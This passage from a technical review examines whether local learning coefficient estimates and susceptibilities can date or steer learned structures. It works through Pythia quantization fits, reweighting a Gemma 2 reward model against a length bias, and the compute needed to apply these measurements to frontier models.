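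The variance formula doesn't remove the effect of a slope, either. A constant slope s adds (nβ)²s²/γ to the variance estimate and subtracts the same amount from the usual one. Computing both would be a good check, since a large gap between them, like the one after the first pass, suggests the checkpoint is on a slope. The late rise in the corrected estimate may also come partly from slopes, because it disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss changes along each walk.

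The correction does not fix errors in the walk itself, and nobody has tried it on a language model. It also takes a lot of computation. At every recorded setting, Cai evaluated 32,768 images (512 batches of 64), more than half of the digit data set.

### Order across checkpoints in Pythia

Nobody can calculate the true LLC of a language model, so Urdshals and colleagues measured something else that should vary with it. If the loss constrains a model's parameters only loosely, storing them less precisely should do little harm. They quantized the models by rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the loss within 0.5 nats of the original.

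In Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC. Linear fits over the selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98. The researchers left some checkpoints out of the fits, and used none after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The estimated LLC rose smoothly with training in all but the smallest models, so anything else that rises smoothly will correlate with it. Urdshals and colleagues note that the curves look similar when they plot the number of values against the training step. A better test would compare models that trained equally long and reached the same loss but differed in how much they memorized.

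The theory also predicts a different curve. For a model with d parameters and a loss tolerance of ε, it gives roughly

bits per parameter ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of values, so the logarithm should rise linearly with λ, but the fits use the number of values itself. Both can look linear over a narrow range, so the fits do not confirm the formula.

Other kinds of compression gave less consistent results:

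- When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress. In Pythia-6.9B the relationship levelled off late in training.
- When they added random noise in proportion to each weight, checkpoints with higher estimates mostly tolerated less noise, as expected. With noise of the same absolute size for every weight, there was no simple relationship, probably because the size of the weights changed during training.
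- When they removed attention heads at random and retrained briefly, the loss curves were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

The LLC estimates are clearly too low. They are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. With a tolerance of 0.5, an LLC of 200 in Pythia-6.9B would imply about 0.00000003 bits per parameter, but even choosing between two values for a parameter takes one bit.

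These estimates also suggest that the adaptive sampler did not solve the problem the Pythia-1B audit found with plain SGLD. With an nβ of 30, an estimate of 200 means that the walk raised the loss by 6.7 nats. Guessing at random among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so the walk must have been at settings where the model barely worked. If the estimates mostly follow the loss curve, as they did in Pythia-1B, they would rank the checkpoints correctly for most of training, but an evaluator could get the same ranking from the loss.

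### Steering a reward model

A measurement with an unknown scale can still be useful. *Patterning in Practice* reports the largest practical test so far, on a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scores answers, and developers train chatbots to earn high scores from it, so its biases can influence what a chatbot learns to aim for. A common bias is to favour long or heavily formatted answers.

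The researchers measured this bias with RM-Bench, which pairs right answers with wrong ones and varies their style. In "easy" pairs the right answer is longer or more formatted, in "normal" pairs the styles match, and in "hard" pairs the wrong answer is longer or more formatted. The original reward model chose the right answer in 87.6% of easy pairs but only 42.4% of hard ones, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

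The method has four steps:

1. Run random walks around the finished reward model. At 400 of the settings they visit, record the loss on each of the three kinds of benchmark pair and on each of 74,508 training pairs.
2. From these losses, calculate the susceptibility of each benchmark loss to each training pair.
3. Choose a target, here a higher loss on easy pairs and a lower loss on normal and hard ones. Find the smallest reweighting of the training pairs that should produce it if the response is linear.
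4. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

They also used the same weights to train three other reward models, without computing new susceptibilities. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
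|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | −1.3 | +13.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |

The new reward models relied less on style but were no better at judging answers overall, which roughly matched the target. Accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points for Gemma 2 9B. Neither benchmark is a fully independent test, because the researchers used RM-Bench to define the target and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing it.

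The weights reflect more than a preference for short answers, since reweighting by length alone did much worse. They also helped explain a serious side effect of the method. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, accuracy on easy pairs fell by 44.1 points. The researchers suspected that the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Setting it back to 1 reduced the fall to 13.3 points and kept the gain on hard pairs. A finer target, with separate goals for five subjects, almost eliminated the side effect but gained only 10.2 points on hard pairs and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

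It is less clear that the geometry of the loss was responsible for the success. With an nβ of 300 and a γ of 50,000, the localizing spring provides about 99% of the confinement in a direction with loss w². The walk is then close to plain random noise, and each weight typically moves by about 1/√50,000, or 0.0045. If the losses are roughly linear over such short distances, a susceptibility mostly measures how well the gradients of two losses align, which researchers can compute without a walk. A reweighting based on gradient alignment would be a good baseline, but the study did not include one. It would also take much less computation than the susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

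### Why steering does not date a structure

The researchers computed all the susceptibilities at one finished checkpoint. Training the original reward model took about 1,200 steps, and its bias toward long answers could have formed at step 100 or step 1,000. The susceptibilities would be identical in both cases if the finished model was the same.

Steering can also succeed with much less accurate measurements. If every susceptibility were ten times too large, the researchers could compensate by adjusting the overall strength of the reweighting, which they tuned by trial anyway. They acknowledge that their reweighting was far too strong for the linear theory to apply, and that only its direction needed to be right. But to determine when a structure formed, researchers have to compare measurements from different checkpoints. A sampler error that changes during training could be mistaken for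 the formation of a structure, or could hide it.

The experiment also began with a known bias and a benchmark that measures it, so running the benchmark at every checkpoint would have shown directly when the bias emerged. Susceptibilities would be useful for dating if they revealed the bias before the benchmark did. To test this, the researchers could compute them at, say, ten checkpoints of the original training run and see whether the responses of the easy and hard losses diverge before the gap in accuracy opens. At 2,000 GPU-hours per checkpoint, that would take 20,000 GPU-hours.

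### What a frontier model would require

The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters in the whole-model LLC experiments and 9 billion in the susceptibility experiments. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, so any estimate of the compute needed for a frontier model depends on assumptions. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Training then takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about 8.3 million GPU-hours if each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

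Urdshals and colleagues needed 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU to estimate the LLC of Pythia-6.9B once, using four walks of 100 steps. If the time grows in proportion to active parameters, the same estimate takes about 51 GPU-hours for the larger model. The table shows the GPU time for 100 checkpoints.

| Measurement at 100 checkpoints | GPU-hours | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model, 400 steps in total | 5,100 | 0.06% |
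| LLC of the whole model, 50,000 steps, as in the linear-network benchmark | 630,000 | 8% |
| LLCs of 1,000 components, 400 steps each | 5.1 million | 61% |
| Susceptibilities, as for the 9B reward model | 2.2 million | at least 27% |

The last row assumes that B200 GPUs are no faster than the GPUs used for training. They would probably be faster, which would make the share higher.

A developer could easily have enough compute to measure the whole-model LLC, but that measurement is the least likely to reveal a small structure such as self-knowledge. Measuring every component separately would be hard to justify, so developers would need another way to choose which components and checkpoints to examine. They would also have to retune the sampler. In the Pythia study, the step size had to fall from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.000003 for the largest, and nobody knows what setting a trillion-parameter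 model needs.

Mixture-of-experts layers send each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. A tiny change in the parameters can send a token to a different expert and make the loss jump, whereas the theory assumes that the loss changes smoothly. Experts also receive very unequal amounts of data. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 65,536 tokens gives each expert about 2,000 on average, but an expert for rare subjects may get almost none, which would make its gradients very noisy. If self-knowledge, which evaluators most need to measure, depends on such an expert, the sampler would be least reliable for it.

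Most checkpoints in a large training run are also far from a minimum of the loss, and the slope at those points can distort the estimate. A developer could copy a checkpoint and train the copy briefly at a low learning rate before measuring it. That should reduce the slope, but the copy might learn something new.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining is harder still. Urdshals and colleagues say that their framework does not yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The theorem for agents requires weighting recorded trajectories by how much more or less likely they have become, and for long answers these weights quickly become useless. Suppose a disturbance randomly raises or lowers the probability of each token by about 10%. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 10, so weights typically differ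 by factors of tens of thousands and a few answers dominate the average. Researchers could generate new answers at every setting the walk visits, but that would take far more computation than reusing recorded ones.

Outside researchers can study Pythia because its developers published 154 checkpoints and the training data. For a closed model, they would need the saved parameters, a sample of similar training data and the ability to compute gradients, none of which comes with ordinary access to a chatbot. A developer could run the measurements itself and publish the curves, but auditors would also need the sampler settings and the distance each walk moved, because the choice of reference loss or units can change whether a curve rises or falls.
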